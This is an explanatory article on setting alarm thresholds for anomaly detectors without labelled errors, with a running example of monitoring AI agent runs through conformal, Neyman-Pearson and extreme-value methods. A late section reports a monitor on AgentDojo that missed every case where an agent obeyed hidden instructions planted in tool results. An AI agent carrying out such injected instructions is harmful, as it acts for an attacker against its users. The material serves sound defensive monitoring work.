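# Setting alarm thresholds for anomaly detectors without labelled errors

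## Scores, thresholds and the two ways a detector goes wrong

Anomaly detection means finding the items in a dataset that do not fit with the rest. Engineers use it to look for failing machines, network intrusions and faults in server logs, and more recently for AI agent runs that have gone wrong. A detector usually works in two steps. It first gives each item a score, which is higher the more unusual the item is. It then raises an alarm for every item that scores above a threshold.

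Setting the threshold is routine when people have a few hundred labelled examples of what the detector should catch. They try several values, count the hits and mistakes at each, and keep the one they prefer. Setting it without such labels is harder. The available data may be examples that people believe to be normal, or past traffic with an unknown number of bad items.

An *error* is an item that the detector should catch, such as a failed agent run or a false answer. Other terms in the literature are anomaly, outlier and novelty. *Normal data* are items that people believe contain no errors. A score measures how unusual an item is, which is only a proxy for whether it is an error. For example, a successful run can score high because it is unusually long, and a failed run can score low because it looks ordinary.

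### From a score to an alarm

The simplest score is the distance from the mean of the normal data, measured in standard deviations. Suppose an agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools) averages 20 tool calls per normal run, with a standard deviation of 5. A run with 38 calls then has a score of 3.6, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 3 but not if it is 4.

When each item has several measurements, the usual extension is the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ their covariance matrix. It accounts for differences in scale and for correlation between measurements. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, applied this distance to simple counts as a baseline for detectors that look for unusual molecules and other graphs. Most of the 12 benchmark detectors they tested missed many structural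 changes that the simple counts picked up, so a crude score can compete with more elaborate detectors.

Text has to be converted to numbers before a detector can score it. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes an obvious way to do this for agent runs: turn each step into a vector with a language model, average the vectors, and give the average to a standard detector. This method did poorly because averaging dilutes a few bad steps among many good ones until the run looks like any other. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because if errors and normal runs get the same scores, a different threshold only changes how many of both get through.

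### Counting false alarms and misses

Suppose a service handles 100,000 agent runs a day. Its operators keep a *calibration set* of 1,000 runs that they believe to be normal, which they leave out of training and use only to set the threshold. They want at most 1% of normal runs to raise an alarm, and at their chosen threshold the detector flags 1,500 runs a day. Suppose also, for illustration, that 1,000 of the day's runs are errors and that exactly 1% of normal runs raise an alarm.

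| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |
| Normal runs | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All runs | 1,500 | 98,500 | 100,000 |

A detector can go wrong by raising false alarms, here 990, or by missing errors, here 490. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed errors, and lowering it does the reverse. The standard measures are all ratios of these counts.

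| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (target value α) | share of normal runs that raise an alarm | 990 / 99,000 = 1% |
| Recall | share of errors that raise an alarm | 510 / 1,000 = 51% |
| Missed-detection rate | one minus recall | 49% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are errors | 510 / 1,500 = 34% |
| Error proportion (π) | share of all runs that are errors | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
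| Flag rate (q) | share of all runs that raise an alarm | 1,500 / 100,000 = 1.5% |

Precision is low even though the false-positive rate is only 1%, because normal runs outnumber errors 99 to one. One identity ties most of the table together:

q = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Without labels, the operators see only the bottom row of the counts. They know q exactly, but they have to estimate, assume or leave open everything else on the right-hand side.

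### Three kinds of data behind the word "unsupervised"

What operators can do depends on which data they have, but papers use different terms for the same kinds of training data. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) calls training on normal data alone "semi-supervised" and keeps "unsupervised" for data of unknown status. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), on radar targets, uses "unsupervised" for both cases and "semi-supervised" for training with a few labelled anomalies. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several AI agents, has a "one-class" group separate from its unsupervised and semi-supervised groups. The data used to train a method is therefore a better guide than these terms to whether it fits a given service.

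If operators have only clean normal data, they can score their normal runs and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those runs exceed. This controls the false-positive rate as long as future normal runs resemble the old ones, but it doesn't measure recall, because the procedure uses no errors. The score itself may also be poorly suited to finding errors. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) explain in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that flagging whatever is rare among normal data is the best possible rule only if errors are spread evenly over the region where normal data lie. When errors are far from evenly spread and overlap heavily with normal data, the rule can perform arbitrarily badly.

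The operators are in a weaker position if they have only an unlabelled mixture. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) writes the distribution of this mixture as (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ generates normal items, P⁻ generates anomalies, and η is the contamination rate, the same quantity as π. The operators can rank everything and flag the top 1.5%, which fixes the flag rate exactly. They cannot tell from the ranking alone which alarms are real, so they need outside information, most often a guess at π. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) describes an intuitive rule that uses this guess to flag exactly as many items as there are supposed to be errors. If the guess is right, precision and recall are equal, because both divide the number of correctly flagged errors by the same total, but their shared value is still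 unknown.

The service in the example is better off than either, because it has normal data *and* a day's unlabelled traffic. Blanchard and colleagues show what the combination adds. Write h₀ for the density of normal items, h₁ for that of errors and h_X for that of the traffic. Then

h_X(x) / h₀(x) = (1 − π) + π × h₁(x) / h₀(x)

The ratio on the right, h₁/h₀, is the ideal score because a threshold on it gives the highest recall at any permitted false-positive rate. But estimating h₁ requires labelled errors. The ratio on the left can be estimated from the two samples the operators have, and it increases with h₁/h₀, so it ranks items in the same order. Operators can therefore train a classifier to distinguish the normal sample from the traffic and hold its false-positive rate at α. In the limit of large samples, this gives the highest possible recall at that rate. They don't need to know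 π, as long as it is above zero. The method can also find errors in the middle of the normal data. One such error looks normal, but many of them make that region denser in the traffic than in the normal sample.

In the finite-sample version of the theorem, however, any shortfall in telling normal data from traffic can reduce recall by up to 1/π times as much. If errors make up 1% of the traffic (π = 0.01), a shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point in the classifier's task can lower recall by ten points. Detecting rare errors therefore requires a great deal of traffic, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge.

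Having both kinds of data also allows a cruder comparison. If the false-positive rate is 1%, normal runs account for at most 1,000 of the 1,500 daily alarms, so at least 500 alarms are real. This calculation needs no labels, but it depends heavily on the assumed rate, and 1,000 calibration runs can estimate a 1% rate only roughly.

### What AUROC leaves open

Papers on detectors most often lead with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC is the probability that a random error scores higher than a random normal item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Doubling every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but every threshold would have to double to flag the same items.

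AUROC also averages over false-positive rates that no service would accept. For example, suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.90. Detector A scores 80% of the errors above every normal run and spreads the other 20% evenly among the normal runs, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Detector B scores every error above 90% of the normal runs and below the remaining 10%, which also gives 0.90. If both thresholds are set so that 1% of normal runs raise an alarm, detector A catches just over 80% of the errors and detector B catches none. To catch any errors with B, the operators would have to accept about 10,000 false alarms a day.

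*Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) warns that a setting that improves AUROC may not give the best detection under practical threshold rules. On one of its data sets, an existing method raised no alarms at any of the thresholds tried.

AUROC is still a reasonable way to compare detectors. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation* reasonably argues that when the error proportion is unknown, a measure without a threshold is more informative than one that depends on a guessed threshold. But computing AUROC requires labelled errors, and operators still need a threshold to turn a detector's ranking into alarms.

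### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

Papers that do report results at a threshold usually give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or twice the hits divided by the sum of alarms and errors. For the running example, F1 is 1,020 / 2,500, or 0.41. To get the *best F1*, the researcher uses the test labels to compute F1 at every threshold on the test set and reports the maximum.

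A service without labels cannot do this, because it cannot count the errors it catches. The best threshold on a test set is also hard to reuse elsewhere, because it depends on the share of errors in that set. According to *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025), existing methods choose a threshold by test performance because the true share is unknown. F1 also changes with the share of errors, as *Anomaly Detection* (2021), a critique of evaluation protocols, points out. With the same recall of 51% and false-positive rate of 1%, the example's detector would have an F1 of 0.67 instead of 0.41 if half the test set were errors.

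Several recent papers on "unsupervised" detection use labels to choose their thresholds. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), a study of a research reactor, computes candidate thresholds from percentiles of the scores and keeps the one with the highest F1. *D2H-AD* (2026) takes the best point on the labelled ROC curve, for consistency, but lists percentile cutoffs and other label-free rules as alternatives. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) explicitly places realistic threshold selection out of scope and uses labels to search for the best F1 in up to 20 rounds of optimisation.

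*K4* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is the oddest case. It reports F1 between 0.989 and 0.992 for a "fully unsupervised" detector for system logs, using the decision boundary that maximises F1. Yet it later criticises earlier methods for tuning thresholds on held-out labels, "an unrealistic luxury in real deployments", and suggests a fixed percentile of the training scores instead, such as the 95th. In the running example, that rule would produce roughly 5,000 false alarms a day.

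Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Undetectable*, call best F1 a standard benchmarking protocol for time series. They want to measure the quality of the scores, and argue that with any particular thresholding rule the results would also depend on the rule. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation* recommends best F1 for much the same reason. This seems right for ranking detectors against each other, but best F1 is misleading if a reader takes it as the performance to expect once a detector is installed. A paper with "unsupervised" in its title and best F1 in its results table encourages that reading.

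Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, used simulated data from a car's powertrain to measure how much the choice of threshold matters. Their label-free threshold was the highest score in a set of unlabelled validation data. With one day of data, it gave an F1 of 0.16, against 0.20 for the best threshold on the test set. With 28 days, the best threshold reached 0.68 and the label-free one fell to 0.04. Each comparison used the same scores and changed only the threshold. The label-free threshold got worse because the validation data contained errors, and more data made it more likely that one very high score would raise the threshold. This was a naive rule tested on a single data set, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about how better rules would perform. Correia and colleagues argue that many publications in the field avoid the problem by using labels, which makes them technically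 supervised. An earlier survey with the same first author, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), also finds that papers often choose thresholds using labelled data that is rarely available in the real world.

Test labels can influence a detector's results before anyone sets a threshold. Lu and Yan audited the code of a benchmark of 12 detectors trained only on normal graphs. For each detector, the benchmark kept the training checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test set, which raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points compared with using the final checkpoint. Of 14 other code bases they examined, eight used test labels to select checkpoints or settings. So even a threshold-free figure may depend partly on labels that would be unavailable in deployment.

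Best F1 is still useful for diagnosing a detector's errors after the fact. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) compares the F1 a detector achieved with the best F1 any threshold could have given it. If the achieved F1 is far lower, the threshold is the problem. If even the best F1 is low, the scores are the problem. Both values must count hits the same way. On one data set the achieved F1 was higher than the calculated maximum, because only the achieved F1 gave credit for a whole anomalous stretch. *NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that threshold calibration is the dominant remaining challenge. But its best possible F1 is only about 0.24, which suggests that the scores are also a good part of the problem.

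*ContraLog* (2026) reports both separately. Its main results, on three public collections of system logs, use a threshold fixed in advance at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal training data. A separate analysis uses the test labels to find the best threshold for each collection, which falls at the 96.1st, 96.7th and 97.9th percentiles. The lowest and highest of these are only 1.8 percentile points apart, but if new normal items score like the old ones, they correspond to false-positive rates of 3.9% and 2.1%, or about 3,900 and 2,100 false alarms a day in the running example.

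## Setting the threshold from the scores of normal data

Without labelled errors, the threshold can be set from the scores of normal runs. The best-known rule sets it at their mean plus k standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 1% of them lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.13% lie more than 3 above it. The rule needs little data, because a few dozen runs are enough to estimate a rough mean and standard deviation, and the normal distribution then gives a threshold for any target false-alarm rate.

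The rule is unreliable when normal scores don't follow a bell curve. Many anomaly scores are distances or reconstruction errors, which cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. If normal scores follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, the share above the mean plus k standard deviations is e^−(k+1). At k = 2.33 this is 3.6%, so operators who expect 990 false alarms a day get about 3,500. At k = 3 it is 1.8%, nearly 14 times what the bell curve predicts. If the scores are instead spread evenly over a range, the top of the range is only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so normal runs raise no alarms at either k. Across all distributions, the share above the threshold can be as high as 1/(1 + k²), so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% requires a k of almost 10.

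More refined assumptions about the score distribution can fail in the same way. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) looks for unusual photon signals in a particle detector and aims to flag 0.1% of normal photons. A threshold from the chi-squared distribution, corrected for the 14 regions examined, flagged six times that share. A threshold based on the ranks of normal scores flagged 0.09%.

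### The empirical quantile, step by step

The rank-based rule has four steps, shown here with the example's numbers.

1. Keep m normal runs out of training. Here m = 1,000.
2. Score them with the finished detector and sort the scores from highest to lowest: T₁ ≥ T₂ ≥ … ≥ T_m.
3. Multiply α by m + 1 and round down to get the rank r. Here 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01, so r = 10.
4. Raise an alarm for a new run if its score is strictly higher than T_r, the tenth-highest calibration score.

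The first step matters because detectors tend to give lower scores to the data they were fitted to. The extreme case is a detector that scores each run by its distance to the nearest training run. Every training run is at distance zero from itself and so scores zero, which means a threshold taken from the training scores would flag practically all new runs.

Practitioners often leave out the small m + 1 correction in the third step. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice of choosing the threshold so that the share of known normal inputs above it is α. With 1,000 runs and a target of 1%, ten runs may score above the threshold, so the usual practice sets it at the eleventh-highest score, while the corrected rule uses the tenth-highest. The usual practice therefore has an average false-positive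 rate of 11/1,001, or 1.10%, which adds about 100 false alarms a day. The correction matters more in small sets. With 50 runs and a target of 10%, the usual practice averages 11.8% and the corrected rule 9.8%.

### The same rule as a p-value

Statisticians usually write this rule with a *conformal p-value*. For a new run with score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (m + 1)

The p-value is small when few normal runs score at least as high as the new one. If nine of the 1,000 calibration runs do, p is 10/1,001, just under 1%, and a tenth would raise it to 11/1,001, just over 1%.

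Raising an alarm when p ≤ α is equivalent to the rule above. The condition p ≤ α means that one plus the count is at most α(m + 1). Since the count is a whole number, this is equivalent to the count being at most r − 1. At most r − 1 calibration scores are at least as high as s exactly when s is higher than the r-th highest calibration score.

The guarantee for this rule requires the calibration runs and the new normal run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which offers the conformal rule as a wrapper for its own anomaly scores, gives the proof in two lines. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The run raises an alarm only if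 it takes one of the top r positions, so

P(false alarm) = r / (m + 1) ≤ α

The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how the detector works. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. The guarantee fails if the calibration set contains errors or if normal traffic has changed since the set was collected.

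Rounding down can leave the average false-alarm rate slightly below the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives this gap, which is always smaller than 1/(m + 1). With 999 calibration runs, the average rate in the example is exactly 1%, but with 998 the rank drops to 9 and the average rate to 0.90%. The same effect appears in the photon study, which calibrated separately in five energy bins of about 6,000 photons each. The highest achievable level that did not exceed 0.1% ranged from 0.083% to 0.100% across the bins.

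### The average and the set in hand

The probability in this proof covers the random draws of both the calibration set and the new run. It is an average over many services that each collect their own calibration set. But one service has only one set, and once it has fixed the threshold, its false-positive rate is a fixed number that may be above or below the target. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a guarantee on average may not satisfy someone with a single set, since a large fraction of users may have unlucky sets.

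Fortunately, the spread follows an exact law. Replace each score by the share of all normal runs that score higher. If scores are continuous, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1. The false-positive rate at threshold T_r is the share belonging to the r-th highest calibration score, so it is the r-th smallest of m uniform draws. This quantity has a known distribution:

false-positive rate at T_r ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

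The Beta law has mean r/(m + 1), which is the average guarantee, and variance r(m − r + 1) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean, while the tail determines how often a calibration set is bad.

In the running example, m = 1,000 and r = 10, so the false-alarm rate has a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points across calibration sets. Nine in ten sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%, or roughly 540 to 1,550 false alarms a day. The rate is above the 1% target in 46% of sets and above 1.5% in 7%. At 1.5%, normal runs alone could account for almost all of the service's 1,500 daily alarms, so the earlier estimate that at least 500 of them are real is unreliable.

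The spread depends much more on r, the number of calibration runs above the threshold, than on m, the size of the set. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(mα), where α is the target rate and mα is about r. With r = 10, the spread is about a third of the rate. Reducing it to a tenth takes r = 100, which at a 1% target means 10,000 calibration runs. With 1,600 calibration items, Bates and colleagues find it very unlikely that a 10% target gives a true rate above 12%, but quite possible that a 1% target gives one above 1.5%. Under the Beta law, the probability of the latter is about 3%.

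The photon study provides a rough check on real data. Across 40 random splits into calibration and test photons, the share of test photons flagged had a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points. The Beta law for five bins, combined with the chance variation among 30,000 test photons, gives about the same figure.

### A threshold that holds with high confidence

Operators who want assurance about their own calibration set can choose a higher threshold. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the rule for choosing it. Tong, Feng and Li first simulated the usual practice on 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 normal items, setting the threshold so that at most 5% of those items were above it. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation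 did no better.

Their remedy is to choose the rank so that the rate exceeds α with probability at most δ, where δ is a small tolerance such as 5%. The rate at T_r exceeds α only if fewer than r calibration runs fall among the most extreme α share of normal runs. The number that do so is binomial, so

P(rate > α) = Σ (from j = 0 to r − 1) C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j)

The operators take the largest r that keeps this sum at or below δ. For m = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, that is r = 5.

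| Rule for m = 1,000, α = 1% | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% | Expected false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 11th-highest score | 1.10% | 58% | 1,088 |
| Conformal rule | 10th-highest score | 1.00% | 46% | 989 |
| High-confidence rule, δ = 5% | 5th-highest score | 0.50% | 3% | 495 |

The high-confidence rule is safe because it targets half the permitted false-alarm rate, but it also misses any error that scores between the fifth- and tenth-highest calibration scores. With more calibration data, the rule misses fewer errors. With 10,000 runs, it picks the 84th-highest score, and the average false-alarm rate rises to 0.84%.

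In small sets the rule may have no solution at all. The highest possible choice is r = 1, the top calibration score. Even that threshold is too low if none of the m runs falls in the extreme α share, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. This has to be at most δ, so a finite threshold requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The guarantee on average has a weaker requirement, which is that m + 1 be at least 1/α. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) notes that, for conformal prediction in general, only a trivial rule is valid when m + 1 is smaller than this. In anomaly detection, that rule is never to raise an alarm.

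| Target α | Smallest m for the guarantee on average | Smallest m for 95% confidence in one set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 99 runs and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest score and the average rate is exactly 1%, but the rate exceeds 1% in 37% of calibration sets. (Readers who check these figures against the original will find 45 given for α = 10% with δ = 5% and 29 for α = 5% with δ = 10%. The formula gives them the other way round.)

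*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) shows that the minimum for 95% confidence applies to any deterministic upper bound that is valid for every distribution, so a rule can't avoid it without further assumptions. If the true rate is just above α and m is too small, a sample without a single false alarm is still fairly likely, and a bound that approved the threshold on such a sample would be wrong too often. Cruder bounds need far more data. Under the stricter error allowance in the paper's protocol, the minimum for a 5% target is 94 units, but the general-purpose Hoeffding inequality needs 958.

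The formulas so far require the operators to fix α in advance. If they look at the scores before picking a threshold, they need a uniform bound, one that holds for every threshold simultaneously. Bates and colleagues construct several. For 90% confidence in a 1% rate, the pointwise rule puts the example's threshold at the sixth-highest score, and their version of the Simes inequality, a tool from multiple testing, puts it at the fourth-highest. With 1,000 runs, the best-known uniform bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, adds 3.9 percentage points to every estimated rate, so it could never confirm a 1% target. Because a uniform bound raises the threshold, it seems worthwhile only if the operators expect to choose the threshold after seeing the scores.

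Operators may also care about the number of alarms they will get over some period, which varies by chance even at a fixed rate. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes a rank rule with two versions, one for the long-run rate and one for a future window of a given length. Over a whole day of the example's traffic, the difference between the versions is negligible, because chance alone gives the daily count of false alarms a standard deviation of about 31, compared with 311 from the choice of calibration set. Over the next 1,000 normal runs, the two sources of variation are equally large.

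### Tied scores

The Beta law assumes continuous scores, but many detectors produce only a few distinct values. Suppose a language model rates each run's strangeness from 1 to 10, and 30 of the 1,000 calibration runs get a 10. The tenth-highest score is then 10, and no run can score higher, so the strict rule never raises an alarm. If the operators instead flag every run that scores 10, about 3% of normal runs raise an alarm, three times the target.

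When scores are tied, the guarantee still holds if the detector raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that ties make the high-confidence bound conservative but not invalid. This strict rule is the right default, but it can prevent a detector from raising any alarms, so an operator who sees none should check for ties before concluding that nothing is wrong.

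Randomisation can recover the lost alarms. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) analyses a classical method in which the p-value is (A + (E + 1)U) / (m + 1). Here A is the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one, E is the number tied with it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. For a run with the top rating, A = 0 and E = 30, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 3.1%, and about a third of these runs raise an alarm. The average false-positive rate is then exactly 1%. However, chance can decide which of two runs with the same rating raises an alarm, and reviewers may find this hard to accept.

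Deng and Fu prove that sorting the random numbers so that the highest scores in a batch get the smallest ones breaks the guarantee. In their example with one calibration score, one normal item and one anomaly, the normal item gets a p-value of 2.5% or less in up to 3.1% of cases. A finer score, such as the average of several ratings, is a better solution where one is available.

### Runs that are not independent

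The rank argument requires only exchangeable runs, but the Beta law and the minimum sizes require independent ones. This difference matters for agent traffic, where one customer or task may produce many similar runs.

Suppose that the 1,000 calibration runs consist of 100 tasks, each run ten times, and that repeats of a task get the same score. The ten highest scores then all come from one task. A run from a new task exceeds them with probability 1/101, so the average false-positive rate is still about 1%. But the rate now follows Beta(1, 100), with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point instead of 0.31. The high-confidence rule gives the same threshold, because the fifth-highest score equals the tenth-highest. The false-positive rate under that rule therefore has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%, while the operators believed the chance was at most 5%.

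The remedy is to count independent units. This example has 100 tasks, too few for a 1% target with 95% confidence. Thai and Nguyen work through the same problem in factory inspection, where engineers want a threshold that will hold for a new category of product, so the independent unit is the category. Thai and Nguyen had hundreds of images but only three or four categories to spare for certification. With categories as the units, all 960 configurations of their protocol returned a threshold at which no alarm is possible. When they treated each image as a unit, the same data gave usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, but those thresholds were valid only for the mix of categories already seen.

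Gao reports a similar shortage for language-model agents. On a benchmark of web tasks, a monitor that reads a model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.874. Gao had only 23 independent normal units for calibration, fewer than the 29 that a 10% target requires. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and Gao does not present the resulting zero false alarms as a success.

### What can be done with a small calibration set

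Several methods are meant to get more from a small set, but none fully makes up for missing data. Resampling is the most practical. In the cross-conformal method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, the operators divide their normal runs into, for example, ten parts and train the detector ten times, leaving out a different part each time. Each run is then scored by a detector that was not trained on it, so all runs serve for both training and calibration. This gives finer p-values than a single split but takes more computation. The guarantee is also weaker, because calibration scores and new scores no longer come from one fixed detector.

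Hennhöfer and colleagues also implement a version that fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores. It can produce p-values of any size, but they stress that it has no finite-sample guarantee. Setting a threshold above the highest calibration score always requires a model of the tail. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* instead supplements the real calibration data with synthetic data, which presumably helps most when the synthetic scores resemble the real ones.

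Randomised p-values help here even without ties, because they can fall between the values that ranks allow. Deng and Fu tested this with Gaussian scores for normal data, anomalies that scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. With one set of 50 calibration scores, the ordinary rule caught 37% of the anomalies and the randomised rule caught 42%. A rule based on the exact distribution of normal data's scores caught 44%.

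The gain came from removing the rounding. With a separate set of 500 scores that was unrepresentative by chance, both rules flagged 5.7% of normal items instead of 5%. When there are no ties, randomisation moves a p-value by at most 1/(m + 1), whereas the error from an unrepresentative calibration set shrinks only as 1/√m, except for the most extreme p-values. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation is generally no substitute for more calibration data. For a service with 100,000 runs a day, collecting more normal runs is probably easier than any of these methods, if someone can confirm that the runs are normal.

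### No guarantee about recall

More calibration data tightens control of false alarms but does not measure recall. A detector that scores every run at random satisfies all the guarantees above, yet at a 1% target it catches only 1% of errors. Tong and colleagues state that they cannot prove any optimality result for missed errors without assumptions about the data.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch errors at the chosen threshold either. Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions in tool results try to hijack an agent. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instructions. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion. Still, Gao could find the failure only by using labelled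 cases, which the operators in the running example don't have.

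## Estimating thresholds for very rare false alarms with extreme-value theory

At a 1% target, the service in the example gets about 990 false alarms a day. If its operators want about ten, they need a false-positive rate of 0.01% (α = 0.0001). The rank-based rule cannot reach that rate with 1,000 calibration runs, because even a threshold at the highest calibration score gives about 99 false alarms a day. Guaranteeing the rate on average would take at least 9,999 calibration runs, and being 95% confident that the threshold from a single calibration set meets it would take 29,956.

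Extreme-value theory can set such a threshold with fewer runs by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it beyond them. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory to alarms on live data. The paper traces the theory to the North Sea flood of 1953, after which statisticians had to work out how high a dike must be for waves to exceed it extremely rarely. Setting an alarm threshold is the same problem, with scores in place of wave heights.

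### The shape of the upper tail

The method starts from a high cut-off u, such as the 98th percentile of the calibration scores. The *excess* of a score above u is the score minus u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that, for most common continuous distributions, the excesses follow one family of curves more and more closely as u rises. The rest of the distribution can have almost any shape. The family is the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

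P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far the excesses spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and a few normal runs score far above the rest. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. Siffer and colleagues compare the result to the central limit theorem, which similarly gives averages a common distribution.

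### Peaks over threshold, step by step

The standard procedure is *peaks over threshold*, or POT.

1. Choose u and count the N calibration scores above it.
2. Subtract u from each of them to get the excesses.
3. Find the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable (maximum likelihood).
4. Compute the threshold from σ, ξ and the target rate α.

The formula for the last step follows from two estimates. About N/m of normal runs score above u, and the fitted curve gives the share of those that exceed u by more than y. Setting the product of the two shares equal to α and solving for the threshold gives

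threshold = u + (σ/ξ)((αm/N)^(−ξ) − 1)

If ξ is zero, this becomes u + σ ln(N/(αm)).

Suppose the operators now collect 10,000 normal runs and set u at the 98th percentile, so N = 200, and the fit gives σ = 0.5. For α = 0.0001, αm/N is 1/200. The table gives the threshold for several values of ξ. The last column applies if the operators assumed ξ = 0 and set the threshold 2.65 above u.

| Shape ξ | Correct threshold, above u | False alarms a day if the threshold is u + 2.65 |
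|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.65 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 6.50 | 83 |

The opposite mistake sets the threshold too high. If the true shape is 0 but the operators use 0.3, they get only about one false alarm every seven months, but they miss every error that scores between 2.65 and 6.50 above u.

An error of 0.1 in ξ is quite likely. With 200 excesses, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 when ξ is near zero. Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, and together they give the threshold a standard error of about 0.36, which corresponds to a factor of two in the false-positive rate either way. For comparison, the rank-based rule would use the highest of the 10,000 scores, which varies with a standard deviation of about 0.64. So POT gives the steadier threshold, provided that the tail has the assumed shape. For a target of one false alarm a day, the rank-based rule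 has no usable threshold with 10,000 runs. POT gives u + 3.80, with a standard error of 0.80, or a factor of five in the rate. (These standard errors are large-sample approximations for an exponential tail.)

POT also lacks the finite-sample guarantee of the rank-based rule. According to the review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a generalised Pareto tail fitted to the calibration scores achieves the target only in the limit of large samples and under certain assumptions.

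A more cautious operator can use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead of the best estimate. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for prediction intervals, where a true value outside the interval corresponds to a false alarm. In simulations with poorly chosen base models, its intervals contained the true value more often than required on average. They became unstable when they were calibrated on 50 points for a target miss rate of five in a million. In the running example, a one-sided 95% bound would raise the threshold to about 3.24 above u, where the expected number of false alarms is three a day.

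The operators cannot easily check whether the extrapolation worked. To confirm with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, they would need 29,956 fresh normal runs with no false alarms. That many runs would be enough to set the threshold with the rank-based rule, without extrapolating.

### Updating the threshold as runs arrive

Siffer and colleagues turned POT into two algorithms for streams. The first, SPOT (Streaming POT), computes an initial threshold from about 1,000 unlabelled values. It then treats each new value in one of three ways:

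- A value above the threshold raises an alarm, and SPOT leaves it out of all later estimates.
- A value between u and the threshold joins the excesses, and SPOT fits the curve again and updates the threshold.
- A value below u only increases the count of normal values.

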